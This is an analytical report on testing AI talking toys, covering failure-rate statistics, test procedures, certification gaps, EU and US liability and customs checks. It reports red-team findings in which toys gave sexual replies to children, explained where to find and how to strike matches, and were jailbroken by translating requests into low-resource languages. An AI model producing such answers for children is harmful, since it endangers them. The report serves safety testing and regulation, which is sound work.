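In 2026 PIRG found that Grok and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The pet also took photos of a researcher unexpectedly, even in its "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims stops it from taking new photos. An authority could use the photo finding more easily than most of the conversation results, because Ropet made a specific claim that a tester can check.

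Common Sense Media lists emotional tone among the data that AI toys collect, which could matter under the AI Act's rules on recognising emotions. But it relied partly on the companies' privacy policies, which describe what a company reserves the right to do. An inspector would still need evidence of what a particular toy sends.

### "Children don't talk like that"

Toymakers can object that these tests are unfair because adult researchers set out to provoke bad answers, and a small child is unlikely to steer a teddy bear towards bondage. PIRG partly accepts the point. It mentions a New York Times report in which someone got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, but notes that this took more aggressive prompting than young children might manage.

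The objection is strongest against using test results to predict what happens in ordinary play, but the results still matter for safety. European laboratories pull on a teddy bear's larger button eyes with a force of 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, though few children pull that hard. Toy tests include rough treatment because the law covers foreseeable use, and a child asking a toy where the matches are is at least as foreseeable as a child tugging at an eye.

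Some toys also failed without provocation. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a test by the British campaign group Set@16 of a plush bunny sold for ages 3 and up. The bunny gave sexual replies to a young child's innocent questions and appeared to imply that a child could consent to sexual touching by an adult. The British government said it was urgently investigating. *AI Stuffy Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You' Completely Unprompted* (Gach, 2026) reports on a soft toy that said the line quoted in the title. These are single cases from a campaign group and a games website, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

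Mortimer's article also mentions a toy that repeated a request for a child to jump off a balcony. The testers had supplied the request, so the incident is weak evidence of how the toy behaves in ordinary play, though it would matter if a stranger could also give the toy such a request to repeat.

In a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of Fairplay called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm" from these toys. She is right that a maker can't rely on a 4-year-old to keep to safe subjects. A laboratory should still address the industry's objection by reporting results from ordinary play and deliberate provocation separately, because a toy that fails in ordinary play is much more dangerous than one that fails only after an adult has provoked it for half an hour.

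### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose the Lyon bear gives a dangerous answer in 1% of its conversations. It would still pass a test of 100 conversations about 37% of the time, because the chance of 100 in a row without a dangerous answer is 0.99 to the power of 100.

To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations, the laboratory needs to run 299 conversations, which brings the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives roughly the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out. After 300 conversations, that rate is 1%. If the laboratory allows one failure, it needs 473 conversations to make the same claim with the same confidence.

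| True failure rate per conversation | Chance that 100 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a child who talks to the toy once a day meets a failure within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 | 4% |

If 10,000 families own a talking toy bear and one child in each family has one conversation with it a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about ten dangerous conversations every day. A laboratory would need to run almost 3,000 test conversations without a failure to rule out that rate.

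A failure rate also depends on whether the tester counts replies or conversations. A bear that goes wrong in 1% of its replies will go wrong in about 18% of twenty-reply conversations. A maker that quotes a low failure rate should therefore state which it counted.

These numbers apply to showing that a toy is safe, but an inspector who wants to show that it is dangerous can start with one good recording of the bear explaining how to strike a match after being told that the user is 4. A measured failure rate would then help to show how likely the harm is.

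### Why 300 trials may be worth far fewer

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. In practice, a laboratory would probably write a limited set of scripts and repeat each one, for example running 30 scripts ten times each. If a bear that passes a script once usually passes it again, the later runs add little information. If the correlation between runs of the same script is 0.5, where 1 means they always agree, the standard correction divides the 300 trials by 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent trials, so passing all 300 trials rules out only failure rates above about 5%.

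Testing the conversation of an AI toy bear requires more variety in what testers say to it. Buying more bears hardly helps, because all of them may use the same model on the same server. Extra bears are more useful in a physical test, where one may have a looser eye than another.

Short scripts cause a bigger problem, which no correction can fix. If a toy bear's guardrails only start to fail after twenty minutes, a thousand two-minute conversations could show no failures. Running 300 twenty-minute conversations takes 100 hours for one model in one language. An authority could do this for a few popular toys using recorded or computer-generated voices, but not for every bear that arrives by post.

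### How a certificate can mislead

Even a careful test covers only the version tested. Owners of Kumma, a toy bear, could change its AI model on a web page. The bear told testers where to find matches when it used the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave step-by-step instructions for striking one when it used a model from the French company Mistral. A certificate that identified the toy only as "Kumma" would cover both versions, even if the laboratory had tested only one.

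It may be impossible to tell from outside which model a toy uses. PIRG could not establish exactly which models the toy Grok uses. It found the companies that may supply the toy's answers, OpenAI and Perplexity, only in the small print about who receives a child's data. Neither the packaging nor the product page for Miko 3 named a model.

Changing the AI model in a toy bear takes little work, as PIRG's quickly built simulated bears of March 2026 suggest, and the plush, battery and label can stay the same. A maker could have the bear tested with an expensive model with strong safeguards, then sell it with a cheap one. A maker might also change the model without intending to evade the test, for instance because a supplier withdrew the old one.

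An AI toy's answers can also vary by language and region. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and got GPT-4 to comply with most of them, though it refused nearly all the English originals. English transcripts from American testers don't prove how the Lyon bear will answer in French, though the gap may be smaller for newer models and for French, which has plenty of training text. A toy may also use different models in different countries, because some AI companies don't offer their services everywhere.

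A seller's test documents may be false. The seller can change the product name on a genuine laboratory report or attach a report for a different toy. An inspector should ask the laboratory for its own copy and check the photos, model number and date against the toy. The European Commission and the CPSC both publish lists of approved laboratories, so an inspector can find out within minutes whether a certifier is authorised to certify toys. Some firms also issue voluntary "CE certificates" that look official but have no standing in EU product law.

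A genuine certificate may not cover what a device says to its users. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can hold a certificate under it without anyone having tested what its AI toy says. In the United States, a children's privacy seal from a programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission covers the handling of data, not the content of answers.

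### A workable test procedure

The inspector should start by buying the bear from the listing that families see, because a sample from the maker may have better settings than the ones on sale. EU market surveillance law lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity, and testing over a home broadband connection would make it harder for a server to detect that the bear is in a laboratory. The inspector should also pay for any subscription. The chatbot in Alilo's bunny costs $4.99 a month, and a test without it would miss the part that failed.

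The inspector should next record exactly what is being tested, including the hardware model, the software versions of the toy and its app, the date, the country, the language, the child's age in the account and every parental control setting. The inspector can ask the maker which AI model the bear uses. The bear's own answer is unreliable because language models often misidentify themselves.

Testers should speak to the toy rather than type into the model behind it. The Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", an abbreviation for a shooting game intended for users 17 and older. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot talked about taunting other players in the game. Nobody would find that fault by typing questions. Software has more trouble recognising young children's speech than adults', so the test should include recordings of children's voices in the local language.

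The test conversations should include both set prompts and free play. Set prompts let the inspector compare one toy with another and results from one month to the next. A tester might ask about matches in the first minute, after ten minutes of stories and again after twenty, then once more the next day to see whether the toy's memory changes the answer. Free play helps find failures that nobody thought to test for. If the set prompts become public, makers will tune their toys to them, so the laboratory should publish the kinds of questions but keep some of the wording secret.

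At the same time, the laboratory can connect the toy to its own Wi-Fi access point and record the traffic. Encryption normally hides the contents, but the inspector can still see when the bear sends data, how much and to which servers. The inspector can compare an hour of silence, an hour of talk nearby and an hour of direct conversation to check whether the toy sends audio when nobody is speaking to it. The traffic usually won't identify the AI model, because the bear contacts the maker's server, which contacts the model provider.

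Two people should judge each doubtful answer separately, using written criteria that cover the child's age and the severity of the fault. A toy for small children should fail at once if it produces sexual content, while a muddled answer about plastic bags might count as a lesser fault. If the judges often disagree, the criteria are too vague for enforcement.

Recordings matter more in a test of an AI device than in a physical test. A laboratory that tests a toy bear for lead can keep a second bear and test it if the maker goes to court. This doesn't work for a talking bear once the maker has changed the server. The inspector needs complete, dated audio of each conversation, including the harmless parts, so that the maker can't claim the testers left out how they provoked the answer.

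The laboratory should repeat a smaller set of prompts after every known update and at unannounced intervals, because some updates will happen without notice. Alilo's second failure shows why an authority shouldn't accept a company's announcement that it has fixed a toy. If a toy fails to connect, as Robot MINI did, the laboratory should record it as untested, not as a pass.

### Standards for what a toy says

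Neither of the main toy standards, ASTM F963 in the United States and EN 71 in Europe, explains how to test a toy's conversation. According to Murray and colleagues, the Toy Association, which represents American toymakers, points out that all toys sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards. Meeting those standards gives little assurance that what a toy says is safe.

Standards bodies have been working on related subjects. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards to support the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. These apply to AI in general, so a toymaker could use them to organise a test, but they probably won't specify how many unsafe answers a toy may give and still pass. A third European body, ETSI, is preparing a standard for connected toys under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it covers protection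 against attackers, not what the toys say. IEEE 2089, published in 2021 by an international engineering association, sets out a process for designing digital services suited to children's ages. It is closer in subject but has no pass mark for a talking toy.

Amazon's new approval system could become a private standard, since a maker that wants to reach American families may care more about Amazon's requirements than a regulator's. But Amazon has not made clear how it will judge a toy. Franz told Giella that the company should make the process transparent and involve people who understand child development. Other consumer advocates want states to ban the toys because they do not trust companies to decide what is safe for children (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026). A published test would help under either approach, because outsiders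 could use it to check Amazon's decisions and a legislature could use it to write an exception to a ban.

### Do benchmark scores predict incidents?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, and running one costs much less than testing a toy bear through 100 hours of conversation. A few benchmarks deal with children, including Safe-Child-LLM, from 2025, which has 200 prompts written for ages 7 to 17 and so leaves out the youngest owners of AI toys. A score also applies only to the model as tested, so it can change when a toymaker adds instructions, filters and a friendly character.

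No good evidence yet links such scores to the number of children harmed. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. For each, they recorded the kind of harm and the main failure behind it. The failure was more often in how people deployed, governed or misused the system than in the model.

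The title somewhat overstates what that method can show. The study did not compare the systems' benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether better-scoring models cause fewer incidents. It also depends on what journalists, courts and regulators chose to report, and it covers all kinds of AI, including apps that make fake nude images of schoolgirls. Two coders working separately on 150 of the incidents agreed only moderately about the failures, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat those findings as provisional.

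One of their cases is relevant to AI companions, though it involved an app rather than a toy. A 14-year-old talked to a Character.AI chatbot for several months, became attached to it and died by suicide. The researchers argue that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety limit, so a test that scores messages one at a time cannot detect the danger. They recommend assessing whole sessions. That would improve on a benchmark, and laboratories already do this to some extent when they hold long conversations with a device, but even a twenty-minute test of a talking bear is very different from a child using it for months.

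## Finding a maker or representative who can be held responsible

A recording of the Lyon bear explaining how to strike a match is useful only if an authority can send it to someone who must act on it. If a French shop imports a thousand bears, the authority can go to the shop, which has an address, stock and a bank account in France, but if a family orders one bear from a seller in Shenzhen, the family may be the only party to the sale inside the EU.

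French authorities can still issue an order to the seller, because EU law covers offers aimed at French buyers. But French inspectors have no power to enter premises in Shenzhen, and courts generally refuse to collect fines for a foreign government. The seller can ignore the order, close its account and list the same bear under another name.

### The business that must answer in the EU

The EU tries to prevent this by forbidding the sale unless a business in the EU, usually called the responsible person, has taken on certain tasks. The EU's market surveillance regulation applies this rule to toys and to radio equipment, so the bear needs a responsible person on both counts.

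Four kinds of business can fill the role. A manufacturer can if it is based in the EU. If it is based elsewhere, an importer can, meaning an EU business that places a foreign product on the EU market. The family isn't an importer, because it bought the bear for its own use. The manufacturer can also give an EU business a written mandate to act as its authorised representative. If none of these exists, the role falls to any EU fulfilment service provider that handles the bear.

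If a seller stores its toy bears in a warehouse near Lille, the warehouse company may be responsible for them by default. If the seller instead posts each bear from Shenzhen, only a parcel carrier handles it, and carriers are exempt from this responsibility. The seller then needs an authorised representative. Without one, the sale is illegal, but the authority still has nobody in France to pursue.

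The responsible person's tasks are mostly paperwork and cooperation. It must check that the maker has drawn up the declaration of conformity and technical documents, and supply them to the authorities on request. If it has reason to believe that the bear presents a risk, it must tell the authorities and make sure that somebody corrects the problem. It does not have to test the bear's responses itself.

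The European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), adds two duties for some products. The responsible person must, where appropriate, regularly check that the product matches its documents, and businesses must on request name whoever supplied embedded software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) confirm that these duties do not apply to products that have their own harmonised safety law. Neither duty therefore covers the bear, and the responsible person for a talking toy may have less to check than the one for a bookshelf.

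| Business | What an authority can require | What an injured family could claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU importer | Check the toy before sale, add its own name and address, withdraw or recall a dangerous toy | Compensation, as if it were the manufacturer |
| Authorised representative | Supply documents and see that somebody corrects the fault | Compensation, under the new liability directive |
| EU fulfilment provider | The same, if no other EU business is responsible | Compensation, if there is no importer or representative |
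| US importer | Certify the toy, report hazards, carry out a recall | Damages under state law |

Each EU country sets its own fines. An authority can fine a maker's representative for neglecting its own tasks, but not normally for the maker's decision to sell a toy bear without a working filter.

These businesses will soon face a greater risk of having to pay compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the authorised representative, or from a fulfilment provider if there is neither. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A company that now lends its address to hundreds of sellers it doesn't know for a small fee may start to ask what they sell.

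### The American importer

In the United States, the importer of record is the party that files the customs entry and owes the duty. It can be the goods' owner or buyer, or a licensed customs broker acting for the owner or buyer. It must use reasonable care in describing and valuing the goods, and customs can penalise false statements.

Product safety law adds heavier duties because it treats anyone who imports a consumer product as its manufacturer. The importer must certify any toys it imports and report substantial hazards to the CPSC, and it may also have to pay for a recall. The maximum civil penalty in 2026 is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

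These powers work well against a company that imports a container of bears. For a single parcel, the CPSC's certification rules treat whoever caused the product to enter the country as the importer, but the agency does not normally apply this to a consumer buying for personal use. That is fair to the Los Angeles family, but it leaves the seller in Shenzhen as the obvious target for enforcement.

### Names that nobody checks

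In 2025 Toy Industries of Europe, the trade association for Europe's toy companies, bought 70 unbranded or little-known toys from sellers outside the EU, on seven marketplaces delivering to Belgium and France. Its report, *The online toy safety gap* (2025), states that five listings named no responsible person. Twenty toys arrived with no responsible person named on the product or packaging, and in 11 cases the name online did not match the name supplied with the toy.

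Some of the addresses had postcodes that did not match their streets, and one business appeared in different cities. Spielwarenmesse's *New data* (2025) cites a London address listed in France and a Paris address listed in Germany with a Belgian phone number.

Eight responsible persons were named for 38 of the 70 toys. All 38 had safety problems, compared with 22 of the other 32, which suggests that a frequently used name is a warning sign. The comparison is rough because the association deliberately bought some toys that resembled ones it had already found unsafe. Its members also compete with these sellers. The association did not contact the responsible persons, so it found inconsistent details but did not prove how many of the businesses were fictitious.

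In the second half of 2023, authorities from 11 EU countries examined 215 online offers from outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)63* (2025). They first asked the foreign business behind each offer, normally the manufacturer, to name its responsible operator, and 43% did. They then wrote to the operators named, and only about a third confirmed the role. That left 31 of the 215 offers, or 14%, with a confirmed responsible operator.

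Some of the businesses that didn't reply may have been genuine, so the true figure could be higher than 14%. But even a genuine operator is of little use to an authority if it doesn't answer letters. In ordinary inspections, which include goods in shops, authorities found the name missing in only 7% of checks and incorrect in another 5%.

By 2025 the name of a maker or representative had become easy to find online, with 65 of the 70 toy listings giving one. The law requires the seller to show the name, but a marketplace does not have to verify the address or ask whether the named business has agreed to be responsible for the product. A seller can copy a real company's details from another listing, and an inspector who relies on them may spend weeks writing to a business that has never heard of the toy.

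An inspector can check the claim quickly by asking the named business for its written mandate and the bear's technical documents. The business must provide a copy of the mandate on request. If it can't, the authority can act on that simple violation before tests of the bear's conversation are finished.

The rule has not made products noticeably safer so far. Half of the 108 authorities that answered the European Commission's survey had seen no change in compliance or safety since the rule began in July 2021, and another 37% had no opinion. Most said that responsible operators usually reply when asked about a suspect product, which suggests that the system can work when the named operator actually exists.

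### What the United States got from Apitor

Authorities can sometimes reach the foreign maker itself. Apitor Technology, a Shenzhen company, sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, which Americans bought through Amazon. On 2 September 2025, after a referral from the FTC, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* against the company over the app that controls the robots.

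On Android phones, the app required users to switch on location access to connect to the robot by Bluetooth. Apitor had built the app with JPush, ready-made code from the Chinese company Jiguang that developers use for features such as notifications. The government alleged that once a user allowed location access, the app began sending the phone's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. Jiguang's privacy policy allowed the company to use such data for advertising and to share it with others.

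The government alleged that this had probably happened to thousands of children, and that Apitor had neither told parents nor obtained their consent. That would violate the COPPA rule on children's data, and violating the rule also counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. The government cited Apitor's privacy policy, which promised to comply with COPPA, as evidence that the company knew about the law.

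The case ended without a contested hearing. Apitor hired an American lawyer, waived formal service of the legal papers and accepted the court's jurisdiction for this action, but otherwise neither admitted nor denied the allegations. On 29 September a judge signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which set a civil penalty of $500,000.

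The court suspended Apitor's entire $500,000 penalty because the company could not pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations* (2025). The FTC warned that the full amount falls due if Apitor lied about its finances. Even the full penalty was modest, since the maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation and the government counted each unlawful collection of a child's data separately.

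Non-Chinese companies have also had penalties suspended. In an earlier COPPA case, the U.S. Department of Justice settled with the companies behind Recolor, a Finnish-owned colouring app, for $3 million, with all but $100,000 suspended.

The other terms cost Apitor more effort than money:

- It had 60 days to delete data it had collected without proper notice and consent, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.
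- It must get verifiable parental consent before collecting children's data in future.
- It must submit a sworn compliance report after a year, and for ten years report changes in its contact details or corporate structure.
- FTC investigators may pose as customers to check on it.

An authority could seek similar terms from the maker of a talking bear, such as deleting recordings, naming its AI supplier and allowing unannounced tests. Apitor had reasons to agree because it sold under its own brand through an American marketplace and distributed its app through Google Play. A trader with 200 unbranded bears has less reason to agree, since it would lose much less by disappearing.

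The case also concerned data, for which Congress had written a specific rule. Federal law has no such rule for what a toy says, so a government lawyer would have a harder argument to make, in addition to the problem of payment.

If a foreign seller won't cooperate, a court may still be able to freeze the seller's money. In trademark cases, federal courts often freeze balances that marketplaces and payment companies hold for Chinese sellers. A safety authority could ask for the same order if it can show a legal claim to the money, but it would have to act before the seller withdraws it.

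### Can an authority go after the model provider?

The Los Angeles bear's answers come from an American company with offices and assets, so authorities may be tempted to pursue that company instead of a seller in Shenzhen. If a bear used a Mistral model, as Kumma could, a French authority would have a model provider in its own country. But it is hard to identify a duty that the model provider has breached.

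EU product law offers a weak argument for holding the model provider responsible. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission regards chatbots as products under the general safety law, so a company that offers one to consumers has safety duties. But a provider that sells model access to a toymaker can reply that it supplies a service to a business, and the general law does not cover services. An authority could answer that the provider knew children would use the model. No court has decided which view is right.

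The new liability directive gives an injured family a better argument than it gives the authority. It treats software as a product and can treat a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform a function. The model fits that description well because the bear can't converse without it. If a defect in the model made the bear defective, the family could claim from the provider as well as the toymaker. The provider would argue that its model was sound and that the toymaker had left out the filter. American courts similarly tend to hold a component's maker liable only if the component was defective or the maker helped build it into the product.

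COPPA may give the FTC grounds to act against a provider over data. The version of the rule that the U.S. Department of Justice attached to the Apitor order covers an online service that actually knows it is collecting personal information directly from users of another service aimed at children. A provider that knowingly receives a child's voice straight from the bear could fall under this rule. In the more common design, the toymaker's server first turns the speech into text, so the provider could argue that it collects nothing directly from the child.

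After the Apitor settlement, the FTC told businesses that COPPA can cover third-party software and services. But the government sued only Apitor, the toymaker, and not Jiguang, which allegedly received the data.

A model provider can help an investigation even if it has broken no law. It may hold the toymaker's account name, payment details and usage records, and the FTC can compel an American company to hand over documents. If the authority knows which model the toy uses, identifying the maker through these records may be faster than tracing a false address. The provider can also close the toymaker's account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy.

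### Asking China for help

Only Chinese authorities can inspect the factory or order it to stop. The European Commission signed an agreement with China's product inspection agency in 2006 and set up a channel to pass on alerts about dangerous Chinese goods. In the channel's early years, Chinese inspectors often took no action because they could not identify the manufacturer from the alert. They would have the same problem today if an alert contained only a photograph of the toy bear and an invented company name.

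The CPSC signed an agreement with the same Chinese agency in 2004, and in 2007 China promised to stop the use of lead paint on toys exported to the United States. After that year's recalls, China suspended or revoked the export licences of hundreds of toy factories. The CPSC later opened an office in Beijing. China can act on a large scale when bad publicity threatens a whole export industry, but these agreements don't let a foreign inspector demand that it act on a single toy bear.

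ITIF's *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* reports that Chinese goods made up 33% of imported products under the CPSC's authority between 2017 and 2026 but more than 75% of violations. Some of that gap may reflect where the agency chooses to look. In the Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Unsafe and Online* (2025), European and American consumer groups ask for formal data sharing and joint investigations between the EU, Britain and the United States. That would save three authorities from separately tracing the same factory, though one of them would still need China's cooperation.

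China has stricter rules for conversational AI than for talking toys. Its toy standards and compulsory certification deal mainly with physical and electrical hazards, but its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent children from becoming overdependent or addicted. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider would need a guardian's consent to offer a child emotional companionship, and would have to remind any user to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

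Both texts cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Neither would normally apply to a bear that a Shenzhen company sells only abroad and that uses an American AI model, and toys made only for export do not need China's domestic toy certificate. The same company could therefore sell a carefully restricted bear in Shanghai and an unrestricted one in Lyon. If it sells in both places, a French inspector should ask for the safety assessment of the Chinese version and an explanation of any differences between the two.

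Chinese law can also obstruct an investigation. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Even a maker that wants to cooperate may need permission before it sends a toy bear's conversation logs to French authorities.

### An agent, a bond or insurance

Lawmakers could require foreign sellers to be reachable before they sell. The simplest way is to have them appoint a registered agent, a local person or company that accepts legal papers for them. In 2009 members of Congress introduced the Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, which would have required foreign makers of many products to appoint an agent and accept the jurisdiction of American courts. Congress did not pass it or its later versions. A registered agent ensures that legal papers can be delivered, but the agent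 doesn't owe the seller's fines and can't repair the seller's products.

A seller can also be required to post a bond, which means paying a surety company that promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the seller defaults. American customs law already requires a foreign company that acts as its own importer of record to have both a resident agent and a bond, and a year-round bond must be for at least $50,000. The bond covers import duties and obligations such as returning goods to customs, so people injured by a product can't claim the money. The 2008 law that introduced compulsory toy testing also ordered a study of security for the cost of recalls, but no general requirement followed.

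Insurance would be better for serious injuries, because the cover can far exceed what a small seller owns. Amazon already requires liability cover from sellers whose monthly sales pass $10,000. However, since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to exclude harm from generative AI. A policy with such a clause might cover injuries caused by an AI toy bear's battery but not harm caused by its advice.

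Toy Industries of Europe proposes strengthening the existing EU system by having the responsible person verify a toy's safety before sale, and having marketplaces check the responsible person's contract or take on the role themselves. Verifying safety would cost much more than letting a manufacturer use an address. At an assumed $50 an hour, a 100-hour conversation test alone would cost $5,000, and battery testing would be extra.

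The table uses assumed prices to show how each requirement would affect a seller of 200 bears and a seller of 20,000.

| Requirement | Assumed yearly cost | Per bear, 200 sold | Per bear, 20,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for legal papers | $300 | $1.50 | $0.02 |
| $50,000 bond | $500 | $2.50 | $0.03 |
| Liability insurance | $2,000 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Representative who tests one model | $5,000 | $25.00 | $0.25 |

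The small seller of a $45 bear could absorb the cost of the agent and probably the bond. Testing would cost more than half the bear's price, although several sellers of the same bear could share one test. The existing EU requirement seems cheap by comparison. The few manufacturers that gave the European Commission an estimate put its cost at 1% to 1.5% of their total cost of complying with EU rules, and the consultant that ran the survey thought that might be too high.

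A flat bond also fits the risk badly. A $50,000 bond would refund all 200 buyers five times over, but only about 1,100 of the 20,000. Setting the bond by sales, with a low minimum, would make more sense. A surety may still demand cash from a foreign company with no local assets, which would tie up the small seller's money for as long as the bond lasts.

A government that imposes these costs only on foreign sellers would have to justify the difference under the WTO's equal treatment rules. It could reasonably argue that courts can already reach a domestic seller's assets. That argument is strongest for requiring a verified agent and a modest bond, and weaker for compulsory testing, because domestically made bears pose the same risk.

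## Stopping unsafe devices at customs

If nobody in France is responsible for the Lyon bear, customs officers may be the last officials who can stop it before it reaches the family. They can hold the goods without first finding the seller. But they open very few parcels, and their equipment reveals almost nothing about what a toy will say.

### The parcel to Lyon

The carrier or its customs agent files an electronic declaration with a short description of the bear, its value, the sender, the recipient and a tariff code, which is an internationally agreed number for a type of goods. For low-value parcels, the first six digits of the code have normally been enough. The parcel may not enter through France, since many marketplace parcels clear customs at a large cargo airport in another EU country, such as Liège in Belgium, and then travel on without another check.

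Customs software compares the declaration with risk profiles, which are sets of warning signs such as a sender with a poor record or a type of toy that has often failed tests. Market surveillance authorities supply some of this information. A parcel that matches no profile normally goes through without anyone looking inside.

If something does match, officers check the documents and may open the parcel. Under the EU's market surveillance regulation, they must suspend the bear's release if required documents are missing or look false, if the CE mark is missing or misleading, or if they cannot identify a responsible person. They must also suspend its release if they have any other reason to believe the bear breaks EU product law or presents a serious risk.

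After suspending a toy's release, customs refers the case to a market surveillance authority, which has four working days to ask for the suspension to continue. If the authority doesn't ask, customs releases the toy, provided everything else is in order. The authority only has to make its request within the four days and can finish testing later, so it can still run a test that takes longer, such as a 100-hour conversation test. It can also act against a toy after release, because release does not prove that the toy is lawful.

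If the authority concludes that the bear is dangerous or cannot legally go on sale, customs refuses to release it and records the reason in its data system. This makes it harder for the seller to declare the same bear again at another airport. Customs may also destroy a dangerous product if doing so is necessary and proportionate, at the expense of whoever declared it.

EU customs authorities carried out 387,588 product checks in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*. They suspended 205,888 products and eventually refused 58,391. More than two thirds of the suspensions therefore did not end in refusal, presumably often because somebody supplied a missing document.

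### The parcel to Los Angeles

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the parcel, and the CPSC judges whether the product breaks consumer safety law. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (January 2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the two agencies choose and examine shipments.

Staff at a joint targeting centre in Washington search national shipment and law enforcement data for risky imports, and CBP's systems automatically hold most of the shipments the staff pick. CBP officers at a port can also refer a shipment to the CPSC. CPSC software scores each shipment's risk using details such as its tariff code, and investigators also use what they already know about an importer.

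During an examination, investigators screen toys with handheld devices for lead, other heavy metals and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic). They also ask for the children's product certificate and the laboratory's test report. They have five business days to decide whether to detain the shipment. If a toy fails the screening or its papers are missing, they may send a sample to the CPSC's own laboratory. If that laboratory confirms a violation, the CPSC can ask CBP to seize and destroy the goods or send them back.

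A missing certificate is by itself a legal ground for refusing entry, so an investigator can stop the Los Angeles bear without deciding whether speech can be a product defect.

The audit's figures show that an investigator would rarely get the chance to stop an unsafe device. The CPSC had staff at 23 of 328 ports in August 2025, although its investigators sometimes visit others. In the 2024 fiscal year they carried out about 65,900 examinations, including 13,966 of low-value shipments. About 137 million low-value shipments of children's products entered the country that year, with an average value of about $14.50. Even if all 13,966 examined shipments had contained children's products, investigators would have examined only about one in 9,800 such shipments.

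The CPSC also reported examining 92% of high-risk imports, above its target of 85%. But this measure counts only shipments that the targeting centre had already selected, so it doesn't show how many dangerous products the centre missed. Investigators at airports told GAO that cargo moves quickly there and may leave while they are off duty. GAO interviewed staff at only six ports, chosen mainly for their high volume of children's products, so conditions at smaller ports may differ.

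GAO studied toxic substances rather than AI. The examinations it describes involve scanners and paperwork and do not include talking to the toys.

### An X-ray, a lead scanner and a tariff code

An X-ray of the unopened parcel would show the bear's battery, speaker, circuit board and screws. That could expose a false declaration if the seller had described the bear as an ordinary soft toy. It would not show whether the battery overheats while charging or whether the Wi-Fi chip has a valid authorisation. No image of the toy could show its guardrails, because they are on a server.

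A lead scanner gives a quick reading for the spot it touches, such as the painted eye of a talking toy bear. If the reading is above the legal limit, the customs officer has good reason to hold the bear and send it to a laboratory. A clean reading means that spot probably contains little lead. The scan doesn't test what the bear says, for example about matches.

The tariff code for a toy bear with a chatbot shows little more than that it is a toy. The six-digit code for toys, 9503.00, also covers tricycles, dolls and puzzles. Longer national codes separate some of these, but none distinguishes a bear with a chatbot from one without. Codes are also often wrong. CPSC investigators told GAO that importers give broad or inaccurate codes, which makes children's products hard to find.

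A customs officer could test a talking teddy bear by switching it on, if the battery had any charge and the officer was willing to install an app, create an account and connect the toy to Wi-Fi. Even then, one conversation would be weak evidence that the toy is safe. If the bear gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations, the officer would miss the fault 99 times out of 100.

Customs can therefore stop a toy already known to say dangerous things much more easily than it can discover the problem. A market surveillance authority can buy a talking bear, test it properly and send customs the brand, the seller and a photograph. An officer then needs only a minute to compare a bear in a parcel with the photograph.

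### How many parcels officers can open

About 5.9 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2025, or about 16 million a day. If customs checked one in a thousand and spent 20 minutes on each, the roughly 16,200 daily checks would take 5,400 hours, or the eight-hour shifts of about 670 inspectors. To cover weekends, holidays and sick leave, customs would need about 1,100 inspectors in total.

The real rate is about a fifteenth of that. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that checks fell from 203 per million imported items in 2022 to 82 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. The rate fell between 2024 and 2025 because imports kept growing while the number of checks hardly changed.

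The table applies the same 20 minutes to three rates. The last column assumes that a seller posts 500 bears separately and that customs chooses parcels at random.

| Share of parcels checked | Checks a day | Inspectors on shift | Chance that customs checks at least one of 500 bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 in a million (the 2025 rate) | 1,050 | 44 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,200 | 670 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 162,000 | 6,700 | 99% |

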